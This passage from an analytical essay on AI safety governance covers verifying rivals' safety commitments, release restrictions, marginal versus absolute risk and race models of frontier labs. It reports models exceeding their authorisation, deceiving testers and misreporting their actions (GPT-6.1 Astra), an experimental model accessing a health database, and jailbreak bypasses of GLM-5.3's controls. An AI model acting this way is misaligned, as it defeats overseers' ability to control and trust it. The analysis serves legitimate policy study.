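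When outsiders could easily see a safeguard, a developer's silence about it is stronger evidence that it is missing. Anyone with an account can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and anyone can see whether safety results appeared with a release. Outsiders cannot see who has access to the weights or whether a safety team can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its indicators because companies so rarely disclose it. A missing safety report is therefore much stronger evidence of noncompliance than a missing account of security. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

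The opposite mistake is to treat a published safety document as proof of compliance. Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that its evaluation of the older model still applied, and later said that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which would mean that the public had a safety document for the wrong model during that week.

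Companies also revise the documents that contain their commitments. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or announcement, but companies failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes in those revisions. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the general type of commitment counts as identifying the change. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels in a revision that replaced a numerical example of accelerated AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, with a comparison to "historical rates". Language models did much of the classification for this study and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are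 uncertain, but two other models that reclassified a sample also found mostly weakening. Companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label, so anyone checking compliance should save a dated copy of the commitment.

A third source of error is that companies define the same safeguard differently. Most frameworks call for stronger protection once a model can give serious help with biological weapons. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft's lowest risk level covers information already public, so its standard rises as more information becomes public. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, apply different safeguards, and both honestly report that they had followed their policies.

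A developer and its critics can read the same safety policy differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, requires protections against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research when the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category in February 2026 and, according to the Midas Project, released it without those protections. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the policy required the protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test. A general counsel at Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the text ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

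The evidence does not justify recording this as plain defection. But a company that interprets an unclear safeguard in its own favor just before a launch has given some evidence about how it will treat the next one. It also matters which document contains the promise, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework.

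Finally, looking only at releases misses models that a company already uses internally. OpenAI's legal framework covers models it has deployed externally and, only "in some cases", internal ones. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. An internal model can still escape its developer's control or be stolen, and outsiders may learn about it only when the company prepares a release. A delayed launch also does not show that a company has slowed its research, because its engineers may be using the withheld model to build the next one.

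### How far a signal should move an estimate

Suppose a company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival has a certain safeguard working, and then sees some evidence. Let *a* be the probability of seeing that evidence if the rival complies, and *b* the probability of seeing it if the rival does not. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*).

What matters is the ratio of *a* to *b*. The probabilities below are invented, but they reflect the differences in visibility described above.

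| Evidence | Chance if the rival complies (*a*) | Chance if it does not (*b*) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes a policy promising the safeguard | 90 percent | 60 percent | 69 percent |
| It publishes nothing about the safeguard | 60 percent | 95 percent | 49 percent |
| Outside testers try to defeat the safeguard and fail | 90 percent | 20 percent | 87 percent |

In the assurance game described earlier, a company should take care only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above two thirds. Here the published policy raises the estimate to just above that threshold. If 80 percent of non-compliers would also publish such a policy, the estimate would be 63 percent, which is below the threshold.

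This is a growing problem for anyone who relies on published policies. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the law makes every developer publish, *a* and *b* are both close to 100 percent, so publication no longer helps distinguish developers who comply from those who don't. The law may still raise the starting estimate, because breaking a published promise can now bring a fine.

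Agreement among scorecards is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they can share sources. The Index takes its safety framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study. Someone who counted the same published policy as three independent pieces of evidence would raise a 60 percent estimate to about 84 percent instead of 69. One test by outsiders with real access would justify a larger change than that.

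A company with several rivals needs stronger evidence about each one. If each of five rivals has an 87 percent chance of complying, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five comply is only about 50 percent. To be two-thirds sure that all five comply, the company would have to be about 92 percent sure of each.

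## Weighing a restriction against its costs

A developer that has estimated how its rivals will behave can work out a restriction's benefits and drawbacks. The simplest calculation treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, ignoring that they may speed up or slow down in response.

While a restriction lasts, it prevents harm that people would have done with the model or that the model would have done by itself. It can also give other people time to prepare. For example, if a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain the software, and the weaknesses they fix will stay fixed after the restriction ends.

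A restriction also forces people who would have used the model for ordinary work to go without it or use something worse. The developer loses revenue and may lose its lead, and with it some influence over legislation and other companies' safety practices. If the restriction departs from the developer's previous rule, making the change is a further burden.

A company and a regulator should count some of these losses differently. When a customer moves to a rival, one company loses the revenue and another gains it, so a regulator concerned with the whole public should leave out most of that loss. Losing a lead harms safety only if the developer would have used the lead to make AI safer, and companies have an obvious interest in believing that they would. A developer that counts its lead as a safety benefit should be able to say what it would do with the extra months.

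### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that releasing a model would add 0.4 percentage points a month to the chance of a catastrophe. After three months a rival will have an equivalent model with weaker safeguards. If the developer is still withholding its own model by then, 80 percent of the withheld use moves to the rival, where the same use would add 0.6 points a month. (Adding up monthly percentages slightly overstates the total risk, but the error is small when they are this low.)

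For the first three months, users have no alternative, so waiting reduces total risk by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points. After that, each month of waiting still avoids 0.4 points at the developer but adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 points at the rival, so total risk rises by 0.08 points a month. Waiting 12 months reduces total risk by 12 × 0.4 − 9 × 0.48 = 0.48 points, much less than waiting three months.

If only 50 percent of the use moves to the rival's model, that model adds 0.3 points a month, less than the 0.4 avoided. In that case, waiting 12 months saves 4.8 − 2.7 = 2.1 points.

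| Length of the wait | Points saved if 50 percent moves | Points saved if 80 percent moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 12 months | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 18 months | 2.7 | 0 |

More generally, let *r* be the monthly risk from the use at the developer, *R* the monthly risk from the same use at the rival, and *m* the share of users who move to the rival. Once the rival's model is out, waiting reduces risk only if *r* is greater than *mR*, or equivalently if *m* is less than *r*/*R*. In this example, *r*/*R* is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the rival is as careful as the developer, *R* equals *r* and waiting cannot raise the risk even if everybody moves. The more careless the rival, the fewer users need to move for waiting to increase the risk.

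The same formula gives a developer a reason to spend the delay on safeguards. If the developer cut its own risk from 0.4 to 0.1 points during the three months, the threshold would fall to one sixth. The developer would then be better off releasing as soon as the rival did, unless very few users were likely to move.

Counting the benefits of ordinary use makes waiting less attractive. Suppose a month of that use is worth as much as avoiding 0.1 points of risk. Waiting then gains 0.3 points a month at first instead of 0.4. After the rival's release, users who move to it get the benefit anyway, so waiting deprives only those who stay. The threshold becomes (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 60 percent. Movement to a rival therefore reduces what users lose from a restriction while increasing what the developer loses.

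Giving defenders time has the opposite effect. Suppose defenders can use the model during the first three months and repair enough weaknesses to reduce all later risk by a quarter. A release after three months would then add 0.3 points of risk a month for the rest of the year instead of 0.4. That avoids another 0.9 points, for a total reduction of 2.1. The repairs would also protect the public from the rival's existing customers, whom this example leaves out. A developer that withheld its model from everyone, including defenders, would get little of this added protection.

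### How long a rival takes to catch up

Much depends on the three-month figure, and the best evidence on it concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same overall score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

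These gaps grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. A developer deciding how long to wait should care more about the gap at launch, because that is when people can switch. The launch gap ranged from 64 to 175 days among five major open-weight releases Raschka lists.

Cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, may take longer to spread. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. With a lag of six and a half months and 80 percent movement, the best possible wait in the example would save 2.6 points instead of 1.2.

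Other testers found shorter lags. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall, so cyber is not always where open models are weakest.

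Public test scores may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

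All these figures measure how quickly open models have matched typical progress. A model that jumps well ahead may take longer to match. AISI warned that its measurement did not predict whether open models would repeat the leaps that closed models made in April 2026.

A customer who wants a useful product may be able to switch to another company's closed model without waiting for an open-weight one. An attacker needs a model that is useful and also has weak safeguards. A developer therefore has to estimate separately how long it will take for other models to draw away its business and for other models to enable the harm. The first period will often be shorter.

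### How much use would move

There is much less evidence on the share of customers who move. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government decided to block foreign access to it. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the suspension as an opening for Chinese rivals, but that doesn't show how many customers left.

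Some customers prepare to move before any particular restriction affects them. The security firm Hacktron tested eight models in its bug-finding system to see whether it could rely less on the leading closed models. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that export controls and hidden safeguards had made those models risky to depend on. Open models found slightly fewer flaws than the best closed ones. This is one firm's test on one small application, but a firm that has already built and tested a replacement can switch quickly when the next restriction comes.

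To calculate risk, the developer should estimate how much of the harmful use moves to the rival, which could be very different from the share of customers who move. An attacker who wants a model without safeguards would choose the rival's whether or not the developer had released a protected one, so withholding the protected model does not send that attacker to the rival. The developer should count only people who would have done harm with its own model and will do it with the rival's instead. Some of them will be careless rather than malicious.

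There is better evidence that the same use can be more dangerous with a rival's model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) defeated the controls in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

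### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a release is the risk it carries compared with a world where nobody has such a model. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds, given the models and safeguards that others already have. In the worked example, the absolute risk is 0.4 points a month throughout. The marginal risk is also 0.4 points a month for the first three months. After that, with 80 percent movement, it falls to −0.08 points because a release would draw people away from a more dangerous model.

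Some people argue that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, because withholding something already available protects nobody. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applied this argument to Anthropic's restricted hacking-capable model. On Uren's reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries that share intelligence, no longer believed that anyone could limit such abilities to people with good intentions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a related idea to choose which risks to track, requiring that a risk be "net new", among other criteria. A separate clause lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a model less carefully.

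One objection is that a rival's model usually justifies less than people claim. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, mocks the argument that because one genie is out of the bottle, companies should release a bigger one. He put Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, at least four months behind the closed leaders, with six as his best guess. A model that only matches what anyone can already download may add little risk, but a leading model is several months ahead of that. The argument that a release adds little risk is therefore much stronger for a company that is catching up than for the leader.

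Small additions also accumulate. Suppose the existing risk is 1 point a year and each new release raises the current risk by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but after ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 points. If two developers each treat the other's coming release as part of the background risk, both can justify releasing. This is the bad equilibrium of the assurance game, and it can occur even when each developer estimates its marginal risk accurately.

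Marginal risk still seems the right measure of what a single release will change. A company that ignores it may withhold a model at great expense and leave the public no safer. But the estimate depends on a lag that testers put at anywhere from two to ten months, and on the share of use that would move to other models, which is mostly guesswork. A company that wants to release can choose convenient values for both. It would be prudent to use marginal risk to decide timing and to refuse any release whose absolute risk exceeds a fixed ceiling. The ceiling will occasionally block a release that would have slightly lowered the total risk, but this seems acceptable because a fixed limit is harder to argue away. No company can keep the accumulated risk down alone, so doing that needs a regulator or an agreement.

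### The Mythos Preview restriction

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The initial group included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. They were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this kind of release differential access, in which a developer chooses who gets a dangerous ability first.

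Whether the restriction was worthwhile depends partly on how far ahead the model was. Independent tests in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* showed a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit (the code that takes advantage of it).

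Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that, on exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the comparisons in which sceptics had found that GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The sceptics had also pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had led to no catastrophe.

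The evidence on discovery is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise may be due to a much larger search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite human researchers but said it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

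The restriction kept attackers from using the skill in which the model was furthest ahead. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders, meanwhile, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have paid for much of that search without the restriction, but the defenders would then have been racing attackers who had the same model.

Defenders' head start lasted a little under five months if it ended when the weights of GLM-5.3 were due, in late August. The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. On Lee and Barry's index, GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached in about January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so if they are right, the head start lasted longer.

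The time helps only if repairs reach the people who need them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to build working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A published repair can show an attacker where the weakness is, so finding 10,000 flaws is worth much less if the repairs don't reach users.

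The downsides are harder to add up. Besides the credits, Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release, an amount that is not public. It also had a strong competitor within eleven weeks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. The restriction also withheld a defensive tool from most defenders. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Z.ai was promoting its own model, but the complaint is reasonable, because small teams maintain software that large companies depend on.

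The restriction on Mythos Preview looks justified for its first months. No rival had a model that matched it on exploits in April, so its marginal risk was almost the same as its absolute risk, and defenders used the extra time. The case for keeping Mythos Preview itself restricted weakened once GLM-5.3 was available to download.

Later events are consistent with a delayed danger but do not prove one. In late October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also says the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. Some of those disclosures may well have come from defenders' searches, which would make them partly a benefit of the head start.

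### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model exceeded its authorisation. The worry was what the model might do by itself, whereas the main worry with Mythos Preview was what attackers would do with it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests Astra was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks.

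This changes the calculation of what moves to rivals. Unlike an attacker, who looks for another capable model when denied one, a customer who cannot get GPT-6.1 Astra is not looking for a model that exceeds its instructions. Most would keep using OpenAI's existing model or move to a competitor's. If the model they use instead has the fault to a lesser degree, *R* is smaller than *r*, and waiting reduces the risk no matter how many customers leave.

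That condition will not always hold. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. A customer who switched from an OpenAI model to one like GLM-5.3 might be no safer.

The restriction kept users from getting a model with one useful improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

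OpenAI also lost ground to competitors. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published on 23 October, lists the latest scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. In the month of the planned launch, OpenAI's existing Astra model was behind a model whose weights were about to become public. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far GPT-6.1 Astra would have closed that gap, or how much revenue the company gave up.

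The decision's benefits are no easier to measure. It kept a model that misreports its work out of two widely used products and gave OpenAI time to correct the fault. Rai notes that an experimental OpenAI model had earlier accessed an Australian health system's database, an incident that suggests what was at stake. Jain acknowledged that "there's a trade-off" in any decision about safety and alignment, but OpenAI has not quantified this one. Still, the decision requires weaker assumptions than the Mythos restriction, because it could reduce harm even if many customers left and no defender used the time.

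### When a change of rule pays for itself

For a developer, the transition cost includes rebuilding safeguards, renegotiating contracts and making its next promise a little less believable. As with the earlier move from rule A to rule B, the change is worthwhile only if the monthly gain, multiplied by the number of months the new rule is expected to last, exceeds that cost.

Suppose a rival becomes careless, and relaxing a safeguard in response would gain a developer the equivalent of 0.1 points of risk a month. If changing the rule loses the equivalent of 0.4 points, the new rule has to last more than four months to produce a net gain. If each month brings a 25 percent chance that circumstances will make the new rule obsolete, its expected life is 1/0.25, or four months, and the developer can expect only to break even. A developer that expects to return to the old rule afterwards loses 0.4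 points twice, so it needs the new rule to last more than eight months.

This is why adjusting a rule to a rival's every move can work out worse than never changing it. Suppose the rival alternates between three careless months and three careful ones. A developer that adjusts each time gains 0.3 points in each careless period but loses 0.8 by changing its rule and changing it back. It ends each cycle 0.5 points worse off than if it had kept the original rule, even though it always had the best rule for the moment. If the developer also needs a month to notice and respond to each change, its gain falls to 0.1 points, because it both relaxes and tightens the rule a month late.

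Three-month periods are realistic because some open-weight models have matched the leading models within 64 to 95 days. It makes sense for a developer to ignore small or brief changes and respond to large ones that seem likely to last. If relaxing the safeguard gained 0.3 points a month instead of 0.1, the developer would make up the loss from both changes in less than three months.

Customers also bear some of the burden of the transition. Pedhapati and colleagues complain more about models that quietly get worse at security work than about models that openly refuse it, because they can't tell what has changed. A developer can reduce this burden by announcing its changes.

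A developer that restricts a model on its own servers can lift the restriction at any time, but it cannot undo publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, people can keep copies and remove the safeguards, and AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use or withdraw the model. A developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model to customers on its own service.

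## Predicting how rivals respond to one developer's restraint

When a developer holds back, a rival may slow down because it has less reason to fear falling behind, or speed up because the lead is now within reach.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to work out how rivals are likely to respond to one developer's restraint, and how much difference their response makes. Gan models three developers that compete for one commercial prize and share the danger from one another's work.

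### The race

The race runs from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to the first that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task, a span Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a share for research that makes models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, capability research takes 50 percent and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

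Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do, and stronger models speed up work on their successors. Progress therefore starts slowly and accelerates, with about half of the gain in capability coming in the last three months. A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes only about four months later, because it has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

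The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. Its hazard, the rate per month at which it occurs if it has not occurred yet, has two sources. Running a model of a given ability is dangerous for as long as the lab runs it. Training a stronger one adds danger with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research reduces both:

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from the latest advance) × *e*^(−*S*),

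where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard of every later model to 36 percent of what it would have been.

Labs that slow down know more when they reach each dangerous stage, but they also spend longer there. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. At full speed *V* is about 0.083, so if every lab took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

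*V* is positive only because the labs learn something useful about safety in the extra time. If they learned nothing, *V* would be negative at every speed, and no lab would have a reason to slow down, alone or with others.

### What a month of delay costs a lab

Each lab has a business worth *B* if no catastrophe happens. Gan sets the prize for leading the market at a further 3*B*. If all three labs finish together, each has a one in three chance of the prize, for an expected total of 2*B*.

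Finishing first improves a lab's chances of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards speed. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals then wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the labs' businesses and the prize.

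Suppose one lab takes a month longer while the other two carry on. Getting its reward a month later makes that reward worth 0.25 percent less. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3*B*, that is a loss of 0.05*B*, or 2.5 percent of the 2*B* it expected. In total, the delay reduces the value of the lab's expected reward by 2.75 percent.

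In return, the lab is a little more likely to survive. Because only one lab in three has slowed down, total hazard falls by a third of *V*. The delay is worthwhile for the lab if that reduction is at least 2.75 percent, which requires *V* to be at least 8.25 percent.

The same steps work for any number of labs, *N*. Let *r* be the monthly loss from waiting and π the prize's share of everything the labs could win between them, which is one half here. A lab breaks even when

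*V*/*N* = *r* + κπ(*N* − 1)/*N*,

and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that *V* has to reach:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If a common rule delays every lab by one month, total hazard falls by the whole of *V*, and no lab's chance of the prize changes because the labs still finish together. The only loss is *r*, so the delay is worthwhile if *V* is at least 0.25 percent. The threshold for a racing lab is 33 times as high.

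Of the 8.25 percent, 0.25 is the ordinary loss from waiting. Another 0.5 comes from the externality, since a lab that waits protects all three businesses but counts only the benefit to its own. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. When a lab falls behind, its rivals gain the chance of winning that it loses, so this is a loss to the lab but not to the industry.

Gan removes these forces one at a time to see how fast the labs would go without them:

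| | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Racing labs without the externality | 2.75 | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| Racing labs with no reward for speed | 0.75 | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

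The contest's share of the improvement that a common rule would bring depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of that improvement. Removing it after the externality accounts for only 39 percent, and the average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much benefit to make up for any loss, including a lost chance of the prize.

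The common rule in the last row is also extreme. It nearly stops capability research and stretches the takeoff period to almost six years, so it would work only if nobody outside the rule could build the same AI in that time. If the labs can delay by only 12 months, the best common rule sets research at 7.7 percent and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### One lab slows down alone

Gan next holds one lab to a low research share and lets the other two choose their best response. The last column in this table uses the model's payoff formula to calculate from the results what the restrained lab gives up compared with racing.

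| Lone lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all adopt that share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone | Lone lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent | 30 percent | down 1 to 2 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent | 28 percent | down about 4 percent |
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent | 27 percent | down about 21 percent |

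When one lab slows to the coordinated share of 0.06 percent, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of that reduction comes from the lone lab's restraint, because the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about 4 more points and delays their finish by about two months.

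The lab that slows down alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. Its payoff falls by a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles because they are safer and have one fewer competitor. If all three labs slowed down together, each would be more than three times as well off as in the race. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with a large reward for cooperation that no lab can get alone.

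Moderate restraint looks much better. A lab that cuts its research from 50 to 10 percent finishes about ten months behind its rivals and lowers the risk to everyone by 7 points. It loses only 1 or 2 percent of its payoff, because its better chance of survival makes up for nearly all of its lower chance of winning. A company that gave even slight weight to the public's interests would accept that exchange. However, the model leaves out what the company earns from customers before it finishes, and a lab that spends ten months with an inferior product could lose many of them.

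### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab holds back, its rivals are more likely to win the prize. They therefore have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful. But the contest among the remaining labs is also closer, so a month's head start makes a bigger difference to each lab's chances, which is a reason to hurry.

Gan derives how rivals respond when one of *N* labs that start out level slows down slightly. The others slow down too if the prize divided by the value of a lab's business is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is 0 for two labs, so a single rival always slows down. It is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five.

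Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth three times as much as the business. This case is exactly at the threshold where rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown, although they do respond to the larger ones in the table. If the prize were worth only as much as the business, a small slowdown by one lab would make the other two speed up.

Nobody knows how large the prize is. A RAND report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level, discusses when an early lead would turn into lasting economic dominance. On one view it describes, early advantages tend to erode because rivals can invest and imitate. That would make the prize small, which has mixed effects in Gan's model. When the prize equals the value of the business, all three labs initially put only about 8 percent of their computing power into research,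 and the risk is 49 percent. But the labs are less likely to answer one lab's restraint with their own.

The prediction is more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026), if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan's labs can adjust only their speed, not their safety effort, so the two models allow different responses. Since the direction of the response depends on the model and on a prize that nobody can measure, a developer deciding whether to slow down should not count on rivals to do the same.

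*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also provides some evidence from people playing a simplified race. Players based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave similarly, restraint by the leader is less likely to prompt restraint from a rival that is still well behind.

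Rivals can also respond to better safety by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, however, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Likewise, if every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs put all the rest into research. The risk is then 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

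### More labs

Adding labs raises the hurdle because each lab counts a smaller part of the safety it provides and can take the prize from more rivals. Going from two labs to four raises the hurdle from 5 to 10.6 percent a month, research's share of computing power from 11 percent to the maximum of 95 percent, and the risk from 53 to 81 percent.

These figures are based on the assumption that splitting the industry into more labs adds no danger by itself, so the whole increase comes from incentives. If each new lab does add danger of its own, the hurdle no longer has to rise with each one, and each lab may do less research. Total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

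There are probably more than three serious contenders. With Gan's κ, a lab three months behind, such as the maker of the best open-weight model, has odds of about 0.8 to 1 against a leader, so it would still be a serious contender.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous, but they assume a fixed pool of resources, while Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. When the pool is divided among more firms, the firms shift more of it from safety to speed.

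They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a law that slows everyone down while refusing to slow down alone. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether it would support a common rule.

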